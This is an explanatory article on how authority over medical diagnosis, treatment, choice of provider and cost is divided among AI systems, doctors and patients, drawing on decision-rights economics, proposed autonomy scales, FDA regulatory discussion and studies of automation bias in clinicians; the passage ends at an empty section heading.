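# Who Decides in Medicine: Dividing Authority over Diagnosis, Treatment, Choice of Provider and Cost among AI Systems, Doctors and Patients

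## What is a decision right, and who held it before AI?

Medical care involves deciding what is wrong with the patient, what to do about it, who should do it, what it will cost and who will pay. Until recently people made all of these decisions, chiefly doctors, patients and insurers. AI systems now take part in each of them. They read scans, draft treatment plans, renew some prescriptions, shortlist doctors and estimate bills. Many of the newer ones are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, which are trained on text and can answer questions and hold conversations. The spread of AI systems raises the questions of who should have the final say over each decision, who has it in practice, and who answers for it when it goes wrong.

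*Rethinking Health Agents* (2026) describes the usual expectation for health-care AI agents, which is that licensed clinicians and patients keep the final decision. This expectation doesn't specify which decisions belong to clinicians and which to patients, or what it means to "keep" a decision.

A 62-year-old with a painful knee may face four decisions. Somebody has to read the X-ray. If the joint is badly worn, the patient must choose between physiotherapy and a joint replacement. An operation requires choosing a surgeon, and the patient would like to know the price beforehand. The same person need not make the final decision on all four.

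The economists Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". The holder can expect the decision to take effect because the state will enforce it if nothing else does. "Right" has no moral meaning here, so a person can hold a decision right that someone else ought to have.

Jensen and Meckling argued that decisions go better when the person who makes them has the relevant knowledge. This can be achieved by passing the knowledge to the person who holds the decision right, or by giving the right to the person who has the knowledge. Which is better depends on how hard the knowledge is to pass on. A price is easy to pass on, but a surgeon's sense of how knees like the patient's fare after an operation is hard to convey, and so is the patient's sense of what a year of limping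 has been like. Medicine uses both methods. A doctor who explains the options is passing knowledge to the patient, and a patient who leaves the reading of the X-ray to a radiologist is giving the decision right to the expert.

### Formal and real authority

A person can hold a decision right without being the one who actually decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". In one of their examples, a company's shareholders have limited control over the board, while top executives may dominate the board and often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

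Their model shows how this comes about without anyone being lazy or dishonest. A principal holds the formal right, and an agent makes proposals. Each tries to find out what the available options are worth; the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks her favourite option and gets its full value, B. To an uninformed principal the options all look alike, and at least one of them is bad enough that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. She does better to follow an informed agent, whose favourite option is worth αB to her on average. The number α, which lies above 0 and is at most 1, measures how far the two want the same thing. Leaving aside what it costs her to become informed, the principal can expect

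E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The second term, (1 − E)·e, is the probability that the principal rubber-stamps the agent's choice. Suppose she fully understands one case in ten and the agent fully understands nine in ten. The agent's judgement then decides 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of all cases, although the principal could have overruled any of them.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent also gains more real authority when the superior is overloaded, because a superior with too many decisions has little time to learn about any of them. Urgency has the same effect, as does requiring several superiors to agree before they can step in. All three conditions are common in hospitals.

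The model fits the patient and the surgeon rather well, with the patient as principal. It also helps explain some old rules of medical ethics. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body of US doctors, says patients have a right to a second opinion and to a warning of any conflict of interest their physician may have (*1.1.3 Patient Rights*, 2022). A second opinion raises E, and the patient learns something about α from the warning. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) also treats the patient as principal, but it treats everyone behind an AI-assisted service, from data engineers to clinicians, as a single agent, on the ground that patients do not tell them apart.

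### The four steps of a decision

A decision also usually has several steps. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide it into initiation (proposing what to do), ratification (approving the proposal), implementation (carrying it out) and monitoring (checking how it went).

Fama and Jensen wanted to explain how organisations such as large companies survive when the people running them do not bear most of the financial results. They hypothesised that in these organisations, some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them, so that nobody has exclusive control of a decision from start to finish. In a small family firm, one person may do all four, which is tolerable because that person or a close relative usually bears the losses.

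A surgeon who recommends a knee replacement, and would perform it, does not live with the result. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning someone else should therefore approve the operation, and the patient does. The parallel is loose because shareholders can spread their risk over many companies, while a patient cannot spread the risk of a knee operation. If anything, this strengthens the case for leaving approval with the patient. Monitoring is a weaker check. The patient can tell whether the knee still hurts, but not easily whether a poor result came from bad luck or bad surgery, and the follow-up appointment is often with the same surgeon. For the X-ray, there is almost no separation between proposal and approval, since the radiologist who proposes a finding has in most cases also approved it.

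An AI system can enter at any of the four steps, and its degree of autonomy depends largely on which ones it takes over.

### Who had the final say

The formal arrangements for the four decisions are older than today's AI and mostly still stand.

The doctor decides the diagnosis. The patient can refuse the X-ray or ask another doctor to look at it, but does not decide what it shows. The patient does have a claim to be told the diagnosis. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, requires them to give patients the information they want or need to make a decision. Under its guidance, *Decision making and consent*, this usually includes the diagnosis and any uncertainty about it.

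The patient and the doctor each hold a formal right to veto treatment. Under the GMC's *Decision making and consent* (2020), doctors must respect the patient's right to decide, and may not infer that someone lacks the capacity to decide merely because the choice seems unwise. Patients can also change their minds at any time. If a patient asks for a treatment and the doctor still thinks, after discussing it, that it would not serve the patient's needs, the doctor should not provide it, but should explain why and mention the right to a second opinion. So the patient with the bad knee can refuse a replacement that every surgeon recommends, but cannot compel a surgeon to perform one that the surgeon thinks would not serve the patient's needs.

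Informed consent is the procedure that joins these two rights. Under the AMA's *2.1.1 Informed Consent* (2024), it occurs when communication between patient and physician leads the patient to authorise a specific intervention. The physician should assess whether the patient can understand the information and decide independently, then explain the diagnosis where known, the purpose of the proposed treatment, and the burdens, risks and expected benefits of every option, including no treatment. The physician should also record the decision. In an emergency, treatment may start without consent if the patient cannot take part and no surrogate is available. Shared decision-making asks for more than informed consent, because the clinician brings medical knowledge, the patient brings goals and values, and they choose together. *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) divides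 the process into "choice talk", which makes clear that there is more than one reasonable option, "option talk", which describes the options in detail, and "decision talk", which helps the patient weigh them. *From consultation to choice* describes a 2017 revision that replaced the first step with "team talk", an invitation to work on the decision as partners. A signed consent form can satisfy a hospital's lawyers even if none of these conversations took place. Elwyn and colleagues wanted the patient to form an informed preference, which may differ from the patient's initial one.

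Bundorf and Polyakova (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 3*, give a reason for sharing decisions about treatment but not diagnosis. Choosing under uncertainty requires a prediction of how likely each outcome is and a preference, meaning how much the person values each outcome. Reading an X-ray is nearly all prediction. Choosing between physiotherapy and surgery requires both, since two patients with identical X-rays and odds may reasonably choose differently if one wants to go hiking again and the other dreads hospitals. Bundorf and Polyakova add that patients often lack well-formed preferences about outcomes they have never experienced. Clinicians help them form these preferences, and so gain some authority over the part of the decision that is supposed to be the patient's.

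Patients formally choose their own provider. The AMA code, in a passage about medical students, presupposes patients' "freedom to choose from whom they receive treatment". In practice, doctors and insurers narrow the choice. A family doctor refers the patient to one surgeon or a few, and an insurer may pay in full only for surgeons in its network.

Cost differs from the other decisions because the patient has very little formal say over it. The provider or the insurer produces the estimate, and the patient and the insurer bear most of the bill. Under professional ethics, patients have a right to hear about costs. The AMA lists costs, alongside benefits and risks, among the things patients may discuss with their physicians, and the GMC includes any bills the patient will have to pay in the information doctors should share where it is relevant. But the patient does not set the price. The patient's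 decision right is limited to accepting or refusing the treatment, and an insurer that requires approval before it will pay also has a veto.

Who should hold the right to make a decision depends partly on who has the knowledge, who lives with the result, and whether a mistake can be undone. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams, notes that organisations may delegate routine and reversible actions broadly, while costly, risky or hard-to-reverse ones may need stronger authorisation. The table applies all three considerations to the knee example.

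| Decision | Who knows most | Who bears the consequences | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: what the X-ray shows | Radiologist and treating doctor | Patient | Easy at first, since another doctor can reread the image; very hard once surgery has followed from it |
| Treatment: physiotherapy or a new joint | Doctor on the likely results, patient on what matters | Patient | Physiotherapy can stop at any session; a joint replacement is permanent |
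| Provider: which surgeon | Referring doctor and hospital on skill, insurer on its network | Patient | Easy until the operation, then only for later care |
| Cost: what the patient will owe | Provider's billing office and insurer | Patient and insurer | The patient can walk away before treatment, and afterwards can only dispute the bill |

The patient appears in every row of the third column but in only one row of the second. This gap is much older than AI. Because of it, patients have always depended on advice, and whoever gives the advice tends to end up with real authority.

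### Where an AI system fits in

Decision support is software that informs or advises a clinician, who then decides. Autonomous AI is a system whose output takes effect without a human approving that case. A human in the loop is a person who must approve each AI output before it takes effect. A human on the loop is a person who monitors an AI system as it acts and can step in.

For the knee, a radiologist who checks every AI reading before it enters the record is in the loop. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar arrangement for prostate scans, in which radiologists confirm, modify or reject the system's assessment. If the readings went straight into the record and the radiologist reviewed only a selection later, the radiologist would be on the loop. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*,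 use similar definitions and specify that the "human" in the loop means health-system staff and not patients, so an arrangement can have a human in the loop and still exclude the patient.

Two further terms describe the accuracy of a reading by a person or a machine. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Either number alone can mislead, because a system that called every knee arthritic would have perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. Many systems produce a score, and lowering the cut-off for a positive result catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. Choosing the cut-off is also a decision right, usually held by the vendor or the hospital, though few patients will know that anyone has exercised it.

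Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model. In the basic version, the AI finds the principal's best option with probability E and without effort, while a human agent has to work to learn anything. The principal chooses which of them has the final say. If the AI has it, the human's findings matter only when the AI finds nothing, so the human's expected reward for effort is multiplied by 1 − E and the human works less. If the human has the final say, effort is at least as high, though having a good AI as a backup still reduces it. The principal may therefore do better to leave the decision with the human, even though the AI's choices suit her better. This argument no longer holds once E reaches α, because even a human who always did the work would then deliver no more than the AI.

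Real authority can also move without anyone reassigning formal authority. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. Park is writing about companies, but the same thing would happen if an AI offered the knee patient's doctor only two of the three treatments worth considering. Park also points to a layer of authority above the doctor and the hospital, because the vendor's training limits which recommendations a commercial model will produce, and the organisation using the model cannot relax those limits. Park calls this stacked delegation.

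A clinician's signature is therefore weak evidence of who decided. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* sets a stricter test for human involvement, requiring that the clinician have enough information to understand the AI's output, a real opportunity to intervene, and the power to alter, suspend or reverse what follows from it. A radiologist with a long queue of X-rays, each with a finished AI report, certainly has that power, but the queue makes it much less certain that they have enough information or a real opportunity to intervene.

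## How can authority be divided between a doctor and an AI system?

Because a signature shows so little, a useful division of authority has to specify what the AI system may do before the doctor signs and what it may do without a signature. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale based on these two points. The table lists these levels, with illustrative examples added for the patient with the painful knee.

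| Level | Knee example | Who approves the individual case |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | The system finds the patient's earlier X-rays | Nothing needs approval |
| A1: advisory decision support | The system suggests how badly worn the joint is | The radiologist, who decides and writes the report |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | The system fills in a referral to a surgeon, ready to send | The doctor, before it goes out |
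| A3: bounded delegated action | The system renews the patient's anti-inflammatory tablets under rules the clinic has set | Nobody at the time |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | The system manages the pain for months, changing drugs and doses as the knee responds | Nobody at the time |

Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A2, the system starts to prepare orders that can take effect once a person releases them. A doctor who receives advice at A1 has to write the order whether or not they agree with the system. At A2, they can agree with a click but have to rewrite the order to disagree, so the system's proposal becomes the default. This probably worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. Liu and Liu ask for authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who releases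 forty referrals in a row without opening them has not met that condition, even if every signature is valid.

Once a system crosses the delegation boundary between A2 and A3, it may act without anyone approving the individual case at the time, as Utah's pilot schemes for AI prescribing are designed to allow. People still exercise authority, but they do so earlier, when somebody at the clinic decides which patients can have their tablets renewed, at what dose and for how long. The decision right therefore moves from the doctor who sees the patient to whoever writes the rule. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the clinic has ratified a policy instead of a prescription, and monitoring is the main human check left.

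Other work sets a similar boundary between advising and acting. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has levels from L0 to L5 and treats L3 as the transition from advice to delegated execution. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, also distinguishes drafting a set of orders for approval from placing them. It argues that human oversight is most meaningful just before an action that is irreversible or has serious consequences, and much less meaningful as a nominal final review.

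Neither boundary measures how much a system influences decisions. A surgeon who follows every A1 recommendation to operate has given up more real authority than a clinic that lets an A3 system send appointment reminders. Liu and Liu record influence separately, along with how far the system's actions reach over time and how adaptable its scope is. These features describe an arrangement but do not determine its level.

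### Why a product has no single level

Liu and Liu assign a level to each pairing of a task and an action within a particular workflow. Suppose one product suggests the grade of wear (A1), fills in the referral (A2) and renews the tablets (A3). Any single level for the product would be wrong for at least two of these actions. The level also depends on the workflow. If the clinic changes a setting so that referrals for severely worn knees go out automatically, those referrals move from A2 to A3 although the software is the same. The level can also vary from case to case within one task. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) sets out criteria for this and applies them to a tool for histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. The tool would handle some cases by itself and only support the clinician on the rest.

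Liu and Liu also propose two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what the system may do and under what conditions. The term echoes the rules on what a licensed professional may do. An "autonomy safety case" links those permissions to evidence from the actual deployment and describes the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the clinic should withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital may reasonably stay at A1 or A2.

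Grading actions one at a time can miss risks that build up. One renewal of anti-inflammatory tablets may be harmless, but the sixth is dangerous for a patient whose kidneys are getting worse. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* argues that a system's authority should depend on the patient's accumulated condition and on how much can still be put right. As the system runs, its permissions would shrink from delegated execution to restricted execution, then to recommendations only, then to human control. A critical event could suspend autonomous action at once. Liu and Liu's provision for downgrading partly does this. Their scale is still a proposal, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same level to the same action, and of how the scheme would affect care.

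### The FDA's two axes

A level on Liu and Liu's scale reflects what the system may do, not how much harm a mistake would cause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, considers both in its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 18, 2026). Generative AI, which includes LLMs, produces new content such as text or images.

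The FDA's framework rates a function by how independently it acts and how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four levels of independence: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A score for future heart risk is non-directive, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs an action. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

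Renewing the knee patient's tablets would count as autonomous action with moderate potential for harm. The referral is a supervised action and fairly harmless, since the surgeon will examine the patient anyway. The suggested X-ray grade is harder to classify because the harm depends on who receives it. A radiologist can look at the image and disagree, while a family doctor may have to take the grade on trust and the patient almost certainly will. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether functions aimed at patients carry greater risk for this reason, and it raises a similar question about generalists. A chatbot may also begin with general information and become more directive during the conversation. Crowell reports that the FDA doubts whether adding "talk to your doctor"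 makes such advice less directive.

However, the label "supervised" could describe a doctor who approves each order or one who watches orders go out, which is the difference between A2 and A3 for Liu and Liu. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm, the usual measures of device risk. On this reading, harm becomes more probable as autonomy rises because oversight falls. That holds only if supervisors correct more errors than they introduce, which has to be tested and may vary by task.

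### Testing AI somewhat as doctors are tested

The FDA is also considering testing AI systems in a way that resembles the testing of doctors, who qualify without being tested on every possible patient. Regulators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs, but a system that accepts any question has too many possible inputs for this.

Testing would begin with benchmarking, which Crowell likens to board exams, the tests doctors take to certify in a specialty. It could cover clinical knowledge, communication and safety behaviour. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, notes that false confidence and sending every patient to the emergency department would both count as safety failures. Clinical confirmation would follow, and is closer to supervised practice. The manufacturer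 could run the device on past patients' data, or alongside live care with its output hidden from the people giving that care. It could also use actors trained to play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study, which follows patients forward in time. Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) reports that the test would apply to the finished product as people will use it, not to the underlying model alone.

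Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports two possible standards for judging whether an AI device is good enough, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a median clinician. The choice affects who should have authority over whom. About half of clinicians do worse than the median, so in many clinics a device that met the median standard would be more accurate at its task than the doctor supervising it.

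Passing an exam is also less informative about software than about a doctor, because a vendor can update the underlying model overnight. The FDA therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeating the benchmarks and having clinicians review samples of real output. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the product. The argument is reasonable, although Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper approval. But early patients would bear more of the risk while the manufacturer finds out how well the device works. Lenz points out that the FDA has accepted this trade-off in principle before but been reluctant to make it in practice.

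The AMA takes a similar position on AI agents that perform clinical functions. The central principle of its framework, released in October 2026, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and kept through demonstrated performance (quoted in Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The framework is not binding.

The FDA describes its discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy in it, and does not address whether existing law would permit the approaches it discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists major questions the FDA leaves open, including which generative AI functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, and how the grid fits the existing three classes of device. A discussion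 draft in the US Senate would specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which under the federal office for health information technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

Formal guidance may be years away. Covington notes that for an earlier generation of medical AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the current paper has drawn more than 500 comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them.

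### Why leave a decision with the less reliable party?

In the model of Athey and colleagues, giving an AI system the final say can backfire even if testing shows that it usually finds the better option, because a person without the final say works less. In a medical setting, the principal could be a hospital and the human agent a doctor.

B, α, E and e keep their meanings, with E now belonging to the AI and e to the doctor. The doctor has interests too: the doctor's own favourite option is worth b to the doctor, and the hospital's favourite is worth βb, where β, like α, is at most 1. Whoever lacks the final say reports any findings to whoever has it, and the one with the final say follows them if it has found nothing itself. If neither finds anything, the hospital does nothing and gets zero. The hospital can then expect:

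- if the doctor decides: e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B
- if the AI decides: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The doctor weighs the effort of learning the options against the gain from knowing them. If the doctor has the final say, that gain is (1 − Eβ)·b, because a doctor who doesn't learn the options still has a probability E of getting one worth βb from the AI. Without the final say, the gain is only (1 − E)·b.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose B and b both equal 1, α is 0.9, β is 0.5, and effort reduces the doctor's payoff by e²/2. The doctor's best choice of e is then 1 − 0.5E with the final say and 1 − E without it. Suppose also that the AI succeeds 60% of the time, so E is 0.6. If the doctor decides, e is 0.7 and the hospital gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. If the AI decides, e falls to 0.4 and the hospital gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.744. The hospital would get 0.852 with the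 AI deciding if e stayed at 0.7, so it does worse under the AI only because the doctor makes less effort.

| AI reliability (E) | Doctor's e, doctor decides | Hospital's value, doctor decides | Doctor's e, AI decides | Hospital's value, AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.830 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.810 | 0.40 | 0.744 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.924 | 0.05 | 0.952 |

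The hospital does better with the 20% reliable AI than with the 60% reliable one, whether the doctor or the AI decides, because the doctor works harder. It does better still with no AI, unless the AI is more than about 89% reliable. That result depends heavily on how burdensome effort is assumed to be for the doctor, because under the assumption used, a doctor without an AI always finds the answer. Assuming that doctors sometimes miss it, as real doctors do, would make a mediocre AI more useful. If the hospital uses an AI that is more than 87.5% reliable, the AI should have the final say, because the doctor can add little.

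Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI. "Replacement AI" is reliable enough to decide, and the principal, such as a hospital, wants it to be as good as possible. "Augmentation AI" is less reliable and advises a person whose goals match the principal's. The principal still wants it improved, because a better AI hardly changes that person's effort. "Unreliable AI" has the final say, but the principal deliberately keeps it below its technical best so that people stay alert. "Antagonistic AI" leaves the decision to a person but favours options that person dislikes, which gives them a reason to find a better one. A hospital would probably struggle to defend this last design to a patient who received one of the disliked treatments.

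The model leaves out several things that matter in medicine. In its basic version, the AI either finds the right option or finds nothing, and the other party can verify whatever it reports. A clinical AI can be confidently wrong, and checking its answer may take as long as doing the work without it. The model also biases the result towards human control by giving the hospital no benefit from the effort a doctor saves, although a hospital short of radiologists would value those hours. Finally, the example uses a single value of E, while a real system is more reliable on some cases than on others. Athey and colleagues do allow the principal to allocate authority according to conditions that everyone can observe, which would support delegating the easy X-rays to the AI and leaving the difficult ones to the radiologist.

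The model's largest omission is the patient. B is the hospital's gain, and the AI is "aligned" in the sense that it picks the hospital's favourite treatment. Suppose the AI is 95% reliable and the patient values the doctor's favourite treatment at 1 and the hospital's at 0.5. The patient can then expect 0.75 if the doctor decides and 0.48 if the AI does, but the hospital prefers to let the AI decide. If the patient's values are reversed, the AI is better for the patient too, with an expected value of 0.95 against 0.71 for the doctor. In both cases, the model omits the patient's right, under informed consent, to refuse the treatment.

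## Why do doctors miss the mistakes of the AI they supervise?

A hospital that uses AI only to advise still relies on a doctor to catch the system's errors, which is a different job from the one doctors trained for. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, describes this as a move "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". Clinicians who once worked out a diagnosis or wrote to a patient from scratch now increasingly accept, reject or revise what a system has produced. In the knee example, the radiologist used to look at the X-ray and form a view. Now an AI report already on the screen grades the wear as severe, and the radiologist has to work out whether the report is wrong.

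To do that, the radiologist must judge this particular knee better than the system does, which gets harder as systems improve. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, cites studies in which AI systems working alone did better on complex medical reasoning tasks than people who had access to the same systems. It asks what human professionals can still uniquely provide. If the answer is a check on the AI's errors, it matters how often they miss those errors and why.

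### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a doctor to act on an AI's wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the AI did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports both errors from studies of image reading. Readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect, and also when the AI missed a cancer.

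In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors with training in AI are still vulnerable to its mistakes. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other half got the recommendations unaltered. Three physicians graded the participants' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

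The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The partly wrong advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

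The trial was small and used written cases. It had no group of untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, though evidently not enough. Half of the cases also contained AI errors, which is probably far more than a current model would make.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor given another patient's blood results by mistake will also do worse than one given the right results, and few people would call that a bias. This is a good objection. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger difference in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, but wrong information from any source could produce such a difference.

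Researchers could separate the two readings by giving every group of doctors the same wrong advice and varying only its stated source. If doctors followed the advice more often, or checked it less, when they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague, that would be automation bias. If the source made no difference, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right.

A group that received no advice would also help, because nobody knows how these physicians would have done alone. If they would have named the right diagnosis in 76% of cases, then getting three good recommendations and three bad ones left them no worse off than getting none, and the gap between the groups reflects what good advice added. Sánchez treats findings from trials that lack the comparison they need as only a "signal", which suggests a hypothesis without establishing it.

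On either interpretation, the errors got through, which is a problem for a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch them. The remedies may differ, though, because warning doctors about AI in particular will not help much if they would have believed a colleague's letter just as readily.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgement, whether that answer came from an AI or a referral letter. AHRQ describes two related tendencies. In functional fixedness, people struggle to think beyond the most obvious solution, so a plausible AI diagnosis may keep a doctor from considering rarer ones. Confirmation bias may lead a doctor to check an output less thoroughly if it agrees with what they already suspected.

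In principle, a doctor could correct a wrong first answer by watching what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, all with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

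The labels did not predict who would benefit from the drug, since it worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and had no effect in either group in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| Experiment and AI label | Recovery with drug | Recovery without drug | Share of patients treated | Physicians' average rating | Correct rating |
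|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high sensitivity | 70% | 20% | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, low sensitivity | 70% | 20% | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, high sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, low sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients and judged that it worked better for them. They also rated a useless drug almost as highly as an effective one.

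Physicians missed the mistakes partly because the labels shaped the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only three untreated patients for comparison. In the second, the average physician treated 23 or 24 patients in that group and saw about 16 recover. Those patients would have recovered just as often without the drug, but a physician who rarely withholds a drug is unlikely to find that out.

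In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug. So a hospital probably can't identify the doctors at risk by asking how much they trust AI.

The task was much simpler than real care. The physicians had no medical histories or test results, and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors learn to follow tested classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and three untreated patients are too few to provide one. Some of the apparent error may therefore have been sensible deference to the AI. This explanation is weaker for the second experiment, where the average physician left about 25 patients untreated across the two groups and saw about 18 of them recover anyway.

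Neither experiment had a group whose labels came from a human. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public who were not explicitly told that the labels came from an AI. This somewhat supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument, because it suggests that people may defer to labels in general.

### Too little time and too little information

Suppose a radiologist needs five minutes to read and report a knee X-ray unaided, and four minutes to check an AI report properly. Careful checking then saves only one minute. If the hospital bought the system so that each radiologist could handle twice as many X-rays, the radiologist has two and a half minutes for each and cannot check them all properly, whatever hospital policy requires. AHRQ notes the irony that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' mental workload, but clinicians may have to review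 its output less carefully to get that benefit.

*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human oversight to cursory review and approval. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises a warning by the legal scholar Nicholson Price that rushed care, which is most common in poorly funded settings, leaves little time for careful oversight. If so, human review protects patients least in poorly funded hospitals, which also have the least money for other safeguards.

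Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, though. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had more than 12 minutes per case, which is generous for a busy clinic, and they still missed many of the errors.

Doctors may also have reasons to let an error stand after noticing it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's output, the patient may receive unnecessary and potentially harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient's care has been delayed and the doctor may be liable for the delay. Agreeing with the AI is therefore easier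 and safer for the doctor, even though this doctor has no automation bias.

Checking is harder still when doctors do not know how the system reached its output, and AHRQ says they often have limited insight into this. A radiologist can ask a colleague why a joint looks badly worn, and may learn that the colleague was looking at a shadow from a bad camera angle. An AI report may contain only a grade and a score. AHRQ also suggests that doctors who leave their notes to an AI scribe may recall fewer details about the patient, because people tend to remember information better if they produced it themselves. Without those details, doctors may not notice that a recommendation is wrong.

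Doctors cannot detect some errors from any single case. A doctor can notice when a system's output contradicts a patient's condition, but there is no obvious contradiction when the system has become slightly too pessimistic about everyone. Sánchez discusses a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it, its area under the curve was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Finding it required outcomes from many patients, which a doctor reviewing one alert at a time does not have.

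### Rare errors and loss of vigilance

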